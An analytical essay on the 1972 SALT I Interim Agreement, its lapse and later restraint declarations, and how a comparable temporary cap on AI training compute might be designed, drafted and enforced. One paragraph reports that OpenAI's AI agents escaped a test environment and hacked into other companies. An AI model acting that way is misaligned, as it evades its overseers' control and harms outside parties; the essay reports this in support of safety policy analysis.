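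Secrecy helped the Commission but left the public with little information. Muskie told the witnesses that people are more likely to believe a specific charge that gets no specific answer than a general assurance that all is well. Glenn feared that an administration that had campaigned hard for SALT II would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an unresolved question would grow worse and undermine the agreement.

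Jerry Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes the Commission as particularly active under President Carter. The Reagan administration gave it a much smaller role in its first term, from 1981 to 1985, and as charges of cheating grew in the press, the two sides found it harder to discuss them usefully in private.

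## What happened when the five years ran out?

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 with no treaty to replace it. Days earlier, each government had declared that it would keep observing the limits during the SALT II talks if the other did the same. These declarations were not legally binding, but the United States kept to the policy, in one form or another, until May 1986.

### Two years to agree on equal numbers

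The SALT II talks began in November 1972. American negotiators wanted equal numbers of strategic weapons on both sides, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Jackson amendment had set much the same standard, so a president who agreed to unequal ceilings could expect trouble in the Senate. The Soviets had less reason to want equality, since the Interim Agreement gave them 2,358 launchers to America's 1,710. They also again proposed counting American forward-based aircraft.

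Counting heavy bombers, which the Interim Agreement had left out, made equality easier to reach. By 1972 estimates, adding bombers brings the American total to about 2,160 and the Soviet total to between 2,500 and 2,550. The Soviet lead falls from 648 to between 340 and 390.

Nixon met Brezhnev again in June 1974, when his presidency was collapsing, as the Office of the Historian puts it. Gerald Ford succeeded him that August, accepted the American negotiating position as he found it, and met Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November. The two leaders agreed on the outline of a treaty that would last through 1985:

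- Each side could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, meaning ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers.
- Up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs.
- Neither side could build new land-based ICBM launchers.

The total did not include forward-based aircraft, so Moscow had given up a demand it had made since the first round of SALT I.

### What a late limit on MIRVs could do

The Vladivostok limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs came too late to prevent much. The United States already planned to put MIRVs on 1,046 Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles. The limit left room for another 274, enough to fill 11 of the new Trident submarines, which had 24 tubes each. The Soviet Union had only begun deploying MIRVs that year and could still put them on well over a thousand missiles.

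In 1970 the two governments could still have discussed banning MIRVs. By 1974 the United States had spent heavily on them and the Soviet Union was determined to catch up, so they could agree only on a limit high enough for both programmes. The limit also applied to missiles, not warheads. SALT II later set high limits on warheads per missile: ten on the one new type of ICBM it allowed each side, and 14 on submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could keep 308 heavy missiles, five fewer than the American estimate of 1972. With ten warheads each, they could carry 3,080, close to the 3,200 that Gerard Smith's agency had warned of in 1969.

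Still, the negotiators found a way to check a limit on MIRVs without the inspections that Washington had demanded in 1970. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. A similar rule applied to launchers.

The hardest case was a pair of Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaisk. The United States said it could not be certain which launchers there held missiles with MIRVs, so it wanted to count them all as MIRVed. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told President Jimmy Carter in September 1977 that the problem was "artificially contrived", according to the Office of the Historian's record, but he accepted the American position. The rule made the limit easier to check, but it also counted some missiles that had only one warhead.

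### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

After Vladivostok the delegations in Geneva began drafting a joint text, but they could not agree on long-range cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead, or on a new Soviet bomber that Americans called the Backfire. The two sides disagreed about whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber and should count towards the 2,400 limit.

Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on numerical limits at Vladivostok, but not on exactly which weapons the limits covered. According to the Soviet minutes of a White House meeting on 23 September 1977 (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter*, 1977), Carter said he had questioned Ford and Kissinger and was convinced the Americans at Vladivostok had been talking only about ballistic missiles. Gromyko replied that the two sides had made no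 exception for any type of missile. As with "heavy" missiles in 1972, each government's interpretation benefited one of its own weapons programmes.

Cruise missiles were also hard to categorize. The two sides were willing to ban the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea for three years, while allowing them on heavy bombers. But the United States had tested the same missile from the ground, sea and air. Gromyko argued that if the Americans could keep testing it from aircraft, they could later turn out the other versions by the thousand, "like pancakes". His worry was reasonable, because the ban depended on where a missile was deployed rather than what it could do.

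As Carter understood it, Moscow was ready to guarantee that the Backfire bomber's range would not exceed 2,200 kilometres and that its production would not increase. Carter asked for the current production rate, and Gromyko answered that American experts already had that information.

### Carter's new start

Carter took office in January 1977, a little over eight months before the Interim Agreement expired. He wanted much lower limits than Ford had accepted, and spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's proposals. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took two offers to Moscow. The first called for large cuts to the Vladivostok ceilings and restrictions on new technology. The second kept roughly to the Vladivostok ceilings and postponed cruise missiles and the Backfire to a later round, SALT III.

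The Soviets rejected both as inconsistent with what they thought the two sides had agreed at Vladivostok. The modest offer probably failed because Moscow believed it had already won a limit on cruise missiles, and postponing the question would have left the American ones unrestricted.

The publicity did not help. President Carter described the proposals to reporters on 30 March 1977, after spending the afternoon reading dispatches from Moscow (*SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*). According to the Office of the Historian, Gromyko complained in Geneva that May that Washington had commented with "lightning speed" and had distorted what happened.

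*Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) explains Carter's disappointment more generally, arguing that nuclear deterrence involves so many organisations and so much money that it resists sudden change. This fits the events of March. But Carter's new start probably delayed the talks by a few months at most, because disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber had already held them up for two years.

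At the May meeting, Vance suggested splitting the issues among three documents: a treaty lasting until 1985, a new two-year interim agreement, and a statement of principles for SALT III. Gromyko wanted everything in a single treaty. Vance then dropped the new interim agreement and accepted the Soviet idea of a protocol attached to the treaty. The eventual package had a treaty, a protocol lasting about three years, and a statement of principles.

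The protocol was another temporary freeze. It covered issues on which the two sides could not agree to longer limits, including mobile ICBMs and land- and sea-based cruise missiles. Like the Interim Agreement, it barely affected American plans. Vance told senators that it would let planned programmes go ahead and keep American options open after it expired.

The negotiators made most of their remaining progress on numerical limits in September 1977, when Gromyko accepted a separate ceiling on ICBMs with MIRVs and Carter stopped asking for cuts in Soviet heavy missiles.

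| | Vladivostok, 1974 | US position, September 1977 | Soviet position, September 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 2,160 | 2,250 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 (bombers disputed) | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | No separate limit | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,200 |
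| ICBMs with MIRVs | No separate limit | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Heavy ICBMs | No separate figure | 308 | 308 | No increase |

Late that month Gromyko told Carter that the talks had entered the "home stretch". The two sides were close on numbers, only 50 missiles apart on one ceiling and 90 delivery vehicles apart on another. But they had not agreed on testing new missiles, on cruise missile tests or on transferring weapons to allies. Gromyko called these questions secondary, but they helped keep the talks going for nearly 21 more months.

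### The declarations of September 1977

People knew months ahead that the talks might not finish by October. A May 1977 newspaper report, held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, said the two countries might extend the deadline.

Under the 1961 Act, a formal extension would have required a treaty or another vote in Congress. The two governments made separate declarations instead.

On 23 September, the day Gromyko met Carter at the White House, the United States declared its intention to do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement or the goals of the talks while the two sides completed SALT II, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union made a matching declaration on 25 September, conditional on US restraint.

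Each side had announced an intention without promising to keep to it. Either government could change its policy at once, without the notice the Interim Agreement had required, and each would judge for itself whether the other was showing restraint. The 1972 standstill had worked in much the same way, but it lasted only 130 days and had a fixed event to end it.

The agreement "expired as a legally binding document in 1977", according to the 1986 *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council* to President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. Vance and Gromyko continued it through two statements of political commitment, which they deliberately worded differently so that nobody could mistake them for a binding agreement.

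Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, explain why commitments like these can avoid a vote. Both had been government arms control lawyers, and Rhinelander had advised the SALT I delegation. The 1961 Act covers only actions that "obligate" the United States, and a government does not obligate itself by merely stating its policy. They add that the line is not always clear, and that a court might find a supposedly political commitment legally binding.

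Such arrangements can go wrong. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and dismantle many of them. The withdrawals went well, but a senior Pentagon official later reported that Russia had made much less progress than the United States, and that its remaining arsenal of these weapons was probably about ten times as large as the American one. Neither side had a right to inspect what the other had dismantled.

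### Congress and the missing vote

Congress never voted on whether to keep observing the agreement after it expired. Instead, the administration consulted Congress, mainly about the treaty to come. On 3 November 1977, a month after the expiry, Vance told senators at a closed hearing that the outlines of a new agreement were in sight but that he could not give a date (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978).

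The senators asked about cruise missiles and whether American Minuteman missiles could survive an attack. Several were concerned about Paul Nitze, who had served on the SALT I delegation and had just given the press details of the talks. Nitze calculated that by 1985, under the proposed treaty, the Soviet Union could hit about 90 per cent of American missile silos with fewer than half its warheads. Vance called the analysis unfair because it compared each type of weapon separately and ignored how the whole American force would retaliate. But he admitted that the treaty would probably not stop the Soviets from eventually being able to threaten Minuteman.

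Congress did not vote on the lapsed agreement, but it strongly influenced what would replace it. Carter told Gromyko that even a unanimous American government could fail to get an agreement approved. He also hoped that he and Gromyko could win over Senator Jackson, their "common 'friend'", who had tied Soviet trade to emigration.

The legal objection came back in the 1980s. Linhard and Kraemer mention a lawsuit by Hollings, apparently the senator who had opposed the Interim Agreement in 1972. The suit relied on the 1961 Act and had "bothered the President". The objection had some merit. If the United States retires submarines to stay under a ceiling, the ceiling is limiting its forces, whether the president calls it an obligation or a policy. On the other hand, a president may retire submarines for many reasons without asking Congress, and a policy that the president can drop at any time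 does not bind the next president.

### The threat to leave the ABM Treaty

The American delegation had tried to ensure that a fuller agreement would be reached within the five years. On 9 May 1972 it stated that failure to reach one by then could be grounds for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. Moscow wanted to keep that treaty, so the threat was meant to give the Soviets a reason to finish the second negotiation on time.

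The statement mattered even without Soviet agreement, because the ABM Treaty had the same withdrawal clause as the Interim Agreement. The American delegation was telling the Soviets in advance what might lead the United States to use that clause. But the statement's wording was that missing the deadline "could" put American interests in jeopardy, so the president would still have to decide whether it had.

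Carter did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty when the five years ended. By then the threat to withdraw had lost most of its force. In 1974 the two countries had agreed to cut their permitted missile defence sites from two each to one, and in 1976 the United States had shut down its only site. Leaving the treaty would have let the United States build defences that Congress did not want to pay for, while the Soviet Union could have expanded its existing system around Moscow.

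Withdrawal would also have damaged the negotiation it was meant to speed up. In *SALT I* (1972), the RAND analyst Francis Hoeber called the withdrawal option destabilising, because using it after a period of better relations would signal to the world that the superpowers were heading for confrontation. Vance told senators in November 1977 that a failure of SALT would have serious consequences for East-West relations, and that many in Europe would think both sides had given up on improving them.

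The September declarations removed the remaining reason to abandon the treaty limiting missile defences. The delegation had worried that defences would stay limited while Soviet missile launchers did not, but that would not happen as long as Moscow kept to the old ceilings. Carter would have had to give up a working treaty because a deadline had passed, when his own negotiators thought they were close to success.

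Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced the end of the SALT II negotiations on 9 May 1979, according to the Office of the Historian. This was exactly seven years after the statement that had allowed five years for them. The United States did leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, but it left because it wanted to build defences against smaller nuclear powers, not because the talks had overrun.

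### SALT II and the end of restraint

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 300 delivery vehicles, although Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* noted that some of these would be ageing bombers and rockets. The United States had about 2,150 delivery vehicles and could have added more.

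SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Nineteen senators had signed a letter setting out serious concerns. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Carter and Brezhnev nevertheless each said they would observe SALT II if the other side did.

This left the Interim Agreement in what Linhard and Kraemer call "a rather ambiguous status". The 1977 declarations had covered the period of the SALT II talks, which were now over. In 1981 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it did not intend to ratify SALT II, but the following year Reagan said he would do nothing to undercut either agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

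Keeping to the limits was probably easy for both sides in 1977. The United States had no plans for more silos, and the Soviet Union was putting new missiles in the ones it had. By the 1980s, new Trident submarines were bringing the American force up to the 1972 ceiling on submarine launchers. In 1986, Linhard and Kraemer expected the United States to reach that ceiling again in May or June 1989 unless the navy retired more Poseidon submarines.

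Reagan had meanwhile accused Moscow of breaking its commitments, mostly those in SALT II. Officials had found one clear violation of the Interim Agreement, the Soviet use of facilities left at former SS-7 missile sites. They also worried about a missile submarine that the Soviets were converting to carry cruise missiles.

In May 1986 Reagan decided to stop basing American forces on the SALT limits, and his staff had to work out whether this included the 1972 freeze. One option was to drop SALT II and keep observing the Interim Agreement, which they thought the Soviets had violated in less significant ways. This would have kept some constraint on Soviet launchers. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had long supported this option, and Linhard and Kraemer thought the Joint Chiefs would probably also be more comfortable with it.

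Linhard and Kraemer recommended dropping both, because continuing the 1972 limits risked making their inequality permanent. Kissinger had defended the unequal numbers in 1973 by arguing that they would last only five years, but they were now in their fourteenth year.

Reagan agreed, and the White House published his statement on 27 May 1986. (The Federation of American Scientists gives the date as 26 May.) He did not expect American forces to grow appreciably, and said that if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. By then the United States had observed the freeze for more than eight years after it expired, longer than the five years it was legally in force.

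### New START in 2026

New START, a later treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 after a single five-year extension. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, which was close to the Soviet position of September 1977. The two governments had not agreed to do this when the treaty expired. In 1977 the two sides had been negotiating a successor to the Interim Agreement for nearly five years and thought it was almost ready, so each had something to lose by exceeding the old limits. In February 2026 no successor to New START was close to completion.

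## What would a similar freeze on AI training contain?

An AI version of the Interim Agreement would be a short US-Chinese deal that capped the size of new training runs for a few years while the two governments negotiated a fuller one. None of the main proposals takes quite that form, but two draft treaties contain most of the parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a complete agreement with commentary. It would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft.

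### The 1972 terms applied to training runs

The table adapts each main term of the Interim Agreement for a capped freeze, a temporary agreement that no training run may exceed a set limit. Terms marked "Published" appear in at least one of the two drafts, while those marked "Constructed" are adaptations of the 1972 terms that appear in neither.

| Term | Interim Agreement | Capped freeze on AI training | Origin |
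| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted unit | Missile launchers | FLOP used in a training run | Published: Scher and colleagues, Miotti |
| Level | Roughly what each side had or was building | The largest run finished or under way at signing | Constructed (both drafts set 10²⁴ FLOP) |
| Permitted replacement | New missiles in old silos; new submarine launchers in exchange for old launchers | New models up to the cap; limited further training of old models; new chips in exchange for retired ones | Limit on further training published: Scher and colleagues. Chip exchange constructed |
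| Checking | Each side's own satellites and sensors, without interference | The same, plus declared data centres and inspectors | Published: Scher and colleagues |
| Consultation body | A private US-Soviet commission, meeting at least twice a year | A private US-Chinese commission that answers questions within days | Deadlines published: Scher and colleagues. Private commission constructed |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardise supreme interests | The same grounds, with 12 months' notice | Published: Scher and colleagues |
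| Duty to negotiate | Continue talks on offensive weapons | Continue talks on a lasting agreement and an agency to enforce it | Talks on an agency published: Miotti. Talks on a lasting agreement constructed |

Compute, much like missile launchers in 1972, suits a freeze because outsiders can count it. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors could measure a computer's operations per second, its memory and its connections to other machines. It adds that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work.

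The definition of a FLOP still needs care because computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Developers now usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, the draft would let a company train an enormous model in 16-bit arithmetic and claim that none of the computation counted. Scher and colleagues avoid this by converting the work to its 16-bit equivalent or counting every operation, whichever gives the higher figure. The negotiators left a similar gap in 1972 when they limited a silo's "dimensions" without specifying which ones.

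SALT I's allowance for replacing missiles is harder to apply to AI. Just as both sides added MIRVs by putting new missiles in old silos, an AI developer can improve an existing model through post-training, the training that follows the first and usually largest stage. Scher and colleagues therefore give post-training a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. As worded, though, the cap applies to each run and not to the total, so a developer could propose one run of that size after another, and inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse.

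A freeze on training runs alone would also let computing power keep growing, whereas the 1972 freeze stopped the growth in launchers themselves. Launchers last for decades, and a country that wanted more of them after October 1977 would have had to spend years digging silos. A training run ends within months, and if companies can keep building data centres while runs are capped, they can start much larger runs the day the cap ends. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this accumulated computing power "dry tinder" and warns that a badly designed pause could make later progress faster and more dangerous. A rule that new chips may only replace retired ones would prevent this. Scher and colleagues propose a looser rule that would let the governing council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion.

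The proposed consultation procedure is much faster than the Standing Consultative Commission was. A country that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the United States took more than two and a half years to raise its first compliance questions about the Interim Agreement. But the Executive Council, which would handle unresolved disputes, starts with only the United States and China as members and acts by consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site) on its own territory. In this respect the council would be no stronger than the 1972 commission.

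The withdrawal clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues repeats the 1972 wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests almost word for word, but withdrawal would have very different consequences. Under the 1972 agreement, a country could leave and keep its missiles. Under the draft, a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could use force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

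### A ban with no end date

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. A lower cap on post-training would apply to all further work on models that existed before the agreement.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so using unmonitored chips to break the ban would be slow.

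The proposed agreement would be a much bigger undertaking than an interim freeze. It would have no end date and aim for worldwide membership. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a cap on compute alone would let models improve through better methods.

The appendix on stages is closer to the gradual approach of the 1970s. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and the tracking of chips. They would then exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate the ban and test ways of checking it in the third stage, and the ban would take effect only in the fourth. Nixon and Brezhnev followed nearly the reverse order, stopping the building first and leaving most of the negotiating for later. Companies could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages, which an interim freeze could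 prevent.

Scher and colleagues cite SALT I only as one of the agreements under which countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors, though a footnote mentions that it froze missile launchers. They do not discuss its five-year term or use it as a model for a temporary deal. For caps set below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991.

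Other proposals borrow mainly from agreements meant to last. Miotti drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as two of its models. These models suit people who want permanent institutions. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* (2026), an essay on nuclear arms control, describes the Interim Agreement as a product of the political circumstances of its time and not a durable framework, but that is not much of a drawback for a stopgap.

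### The opening pause in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group presents the scenario as a recommendation and says that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The early part of the plan is much like the 1972 agreement: the two sides stop first, keep what they have and work out lasting terms afterwards. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops all new training runs while governments negotiate. Companies can still use their chips to run models they have already trained (inference).

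A pause on new training runs of any size is stricter than a freeze that only bans runs above a cap. It may also be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference and would not need to measure each run. The drawback is that it would stop small, harmless projects too.

The Interim Agreement has no real parallel to what follows the pause. Training resumes, but frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, they pause again and use that AI to work on making more advanced AI safe.

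Plan A favours this over a long halt partly because its authors expect any deal to collapse eventually. Alexander cites the collapse of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the lapse of New START. To keep the computing power from outlasting the agreement, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival power could quickly move against them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its chips before the other could seize them. The 1972 agreement had nothing like this, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting it for a deal of only a few years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20 per cent.

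A commenter on the announcement suggested a variant, "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A* is closer in approach to the Interim Agreement, which limited what the two sides could count and let technology advance, but it would restrict the supply of chips rather than the size of each run.

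### The July letter and a plan for the United States

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it did not propose a limit. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that the signatories were concerned that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research.

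The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it expected a slowdown to be needed only "at some point in the future".

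The signatories' request was like asking for better satellites before anyone had proposed a limit on missile launchers. This is reasonable preparation, since improved American intelligence helped make SALT I possible, but it doesn't commit any government or company to slow down.

A week later members of the AI Futures Project suggested what the US government could do at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

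- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for particular uses, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else.
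- A limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

They describe the pause as a stopgap until the government has measures that allow training to resume. The Interim Agreement had a similar purpose, but the pause would apply to only one country. They recommend moving to an international arrangement as soon as possible.

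### At, above or below present levels?

A freeze at present levels would most closely resemble the Interim Agreement. No developer could exceed the largest run that anyone had finished or begun by a set date, and nobody would have to give anything up. It would be difficult to establish how large that run was. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models, because public data are scarce. The United States faced a similar problem in 1972, when it had to estimate how many silos the Soviet Union was building.

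Developers would also have a strong reason to start an enormous run just before the cut-off. A large run can take less time than the 130-day standstill of 1972, so governments would have to begin an AI standstill when they announced the talks or choose a cut-off date that had already passed.

The governments would have to choose between a single cap and a separate one for each country. Separate caps would follow the 1972 approach and limit the country that was behind to the size of its own largest training run. A single cap would let that country match the other's largest run, but neither could exceed it. Equal limits would also help win support in the US Senate.

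A cap above present levels would be easier to negotiate because it would stop nothing at first. The Vladivostok limit on missiles with MIRVs was such a cap, but an AI cap could start to constrain developers much sooner. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, developers would reach a cap of ten times the present level in 17 to 20 months. Governments could use that time to set up inspections, and they would not have to agree on the exact size of today's largest run. But they would have allowed another tenfold increase before the freeze restrained anyone.

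Miotti set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, as did Scher and colleagues. Around the time the Scher draft appeared, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They argue that nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and that setting the cap too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. A low cap also leaves some margin in case training methods improve.

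They compare this with the 1922 naval treaty, which required countries to scrap dozens of warships. But their draft does not require anyone to delete a model, which weakens the comparison. Companies with the best models could keep running them, while their rivals could not train anything to match. A low cap would therefore protect the leader's advantage more firmly than a single cap at the frontier. The Soviet Union was also behind when it refused Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964.

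A single cap at present levels seems the best choice for an agreement lasting a few years. It would restrain the leading developers immediately without shutting the others out. But the cap would be too high if one more training run of today's size could produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues would probably say that nobody can rule that out.

### How could a president adopt it?

The 1961 Act under which the Interim Agreement went to Congress covers limits on "Armed Forces or armaments", so it would probably not apply to a cap on private training runs. A company that trains a commercial model is not part of the armed forces, and a general-purpose chatbot is not an armament in the ordinary sense.

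It is less clear whether a cap on the government's own models would count as a limit on armaments. Miotti's draft expressly covers military AI, and Scher and colleagues would also monitor sensitive government data centres, with less intrusive methods. A cap that stopped the Defence Department from training models for weapons or cyberattacks could well count. A president could avoid the question by exempting military training, but China would then have good reason to suspect that the largest training runs would move to the Pentagon.

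Congress would probably have to act anyway, because private companies own most of the data centres that train frontier models, and a promise to Beijing would not by itself make it illegal for them to start a larger training run. In 1972 the US government owned every American launcher, so Nixon could comply by not ordering new ones. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require companies to slow down almost immediately. That may be feasible in practice, but officials would still need the legal power to order it.

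Congress has passed laws of this kind before. Scher and colleagues mention the 1998 act that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and the changes to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They also note that the government could take private chips by eminent domain, but would have to compensate the owners.

The simplest approach would be for Congress to pass a joint resolution like the one from 1972, with an added section that made the cap binding on American companies. This single law would approve the agreement and give the government the power to enforce it, without requiring a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If Congress had already passed a law letting the government limit private training runs, a president might be able to conclude an executive agreement and enforce it under that law, provided the agreement did not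 limit armaments.

Matching declarations like those of September 1977 would be quicker still and would not need a vote. But the 1977 declarations covered each government's own missiles. A president who made such a declaration about AI would rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily until Congress passed a law.

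## Would better algorithms undo a cap on training compute?

The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, but MIRVs increased the number of warheads on each one. A cap on training compute would similarly limit how many operations (FLOP) a developer may use in one training run, but not how capable the resulting model is. Researchers get more capability from the same number of operations each year because they keep finding better methods and data.

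Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a cap holds runs at C operations and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the largest permitted run t years after the base year has an effective size of C × gᵗ.

### What a fixed cap would allow

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply the effective compute of a training run by about six each year. If governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and left the cap unchanged, the effective compute of the largest run would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and about 7,800 in five years, the term of the Interim Agreement. To hold effective compute constant, they would have to lower the cap to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by the end of the fifth year.

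The number of warheads grew far more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. American missiles carried about 1,900 warheads in 1970 and, by the earlier calculation, 7,300 at the end of 1977, on almost the same number of launchers. Algorithms improving sixfold a year would make a comparable fourfold gain in about nine months. The United States also had to build and install every warhead, and the throw-weight of its missiles limited how many they could carry. A better algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, and nobody knows how far efficiency can rise.

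But on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency accounts for about 0.3 units of that. Under a fixed cap, models would keep improving at a little over half the usual pace. Five years would multiply effective compute by 7,776 but add only 1.5 units of capability, nearly one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

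### How certain is the sixfold figure?

It is quite uncertain whether better algorithms would undo a cap on training compute. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, and modelled it as k × ln(FLOP) + b. The slope k is how much capability rises with ln(FLOP), and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

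The estimated yearly gain from better algorithms depends heavily on which Llama family the researchers used. The first two families gave gains of fivefold and fourfold, and the third gave twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers trust the third family least because its result is far above earlier estimates.

Estimates in other studies vary almost as widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for only 2.1-fold growth a year between 2012 and 2023. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

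| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in six months | Growth in five years | Cap needed after five years to cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.4 times | 41 times | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 times (low estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 1.7 times | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.4 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times (high estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 7.7 times | 778 million times | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

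Even the slowest of these rates would seriously weaken a five-year cap. The fastest is hard to believe as a five-year average.

The rate may also have risen since Ho and colleagues collected their data. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text after their initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures combine the effects of compute, data and algorithms, so they do not show how fast algorithms alone are improving.

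### Do the gains depend on scale?

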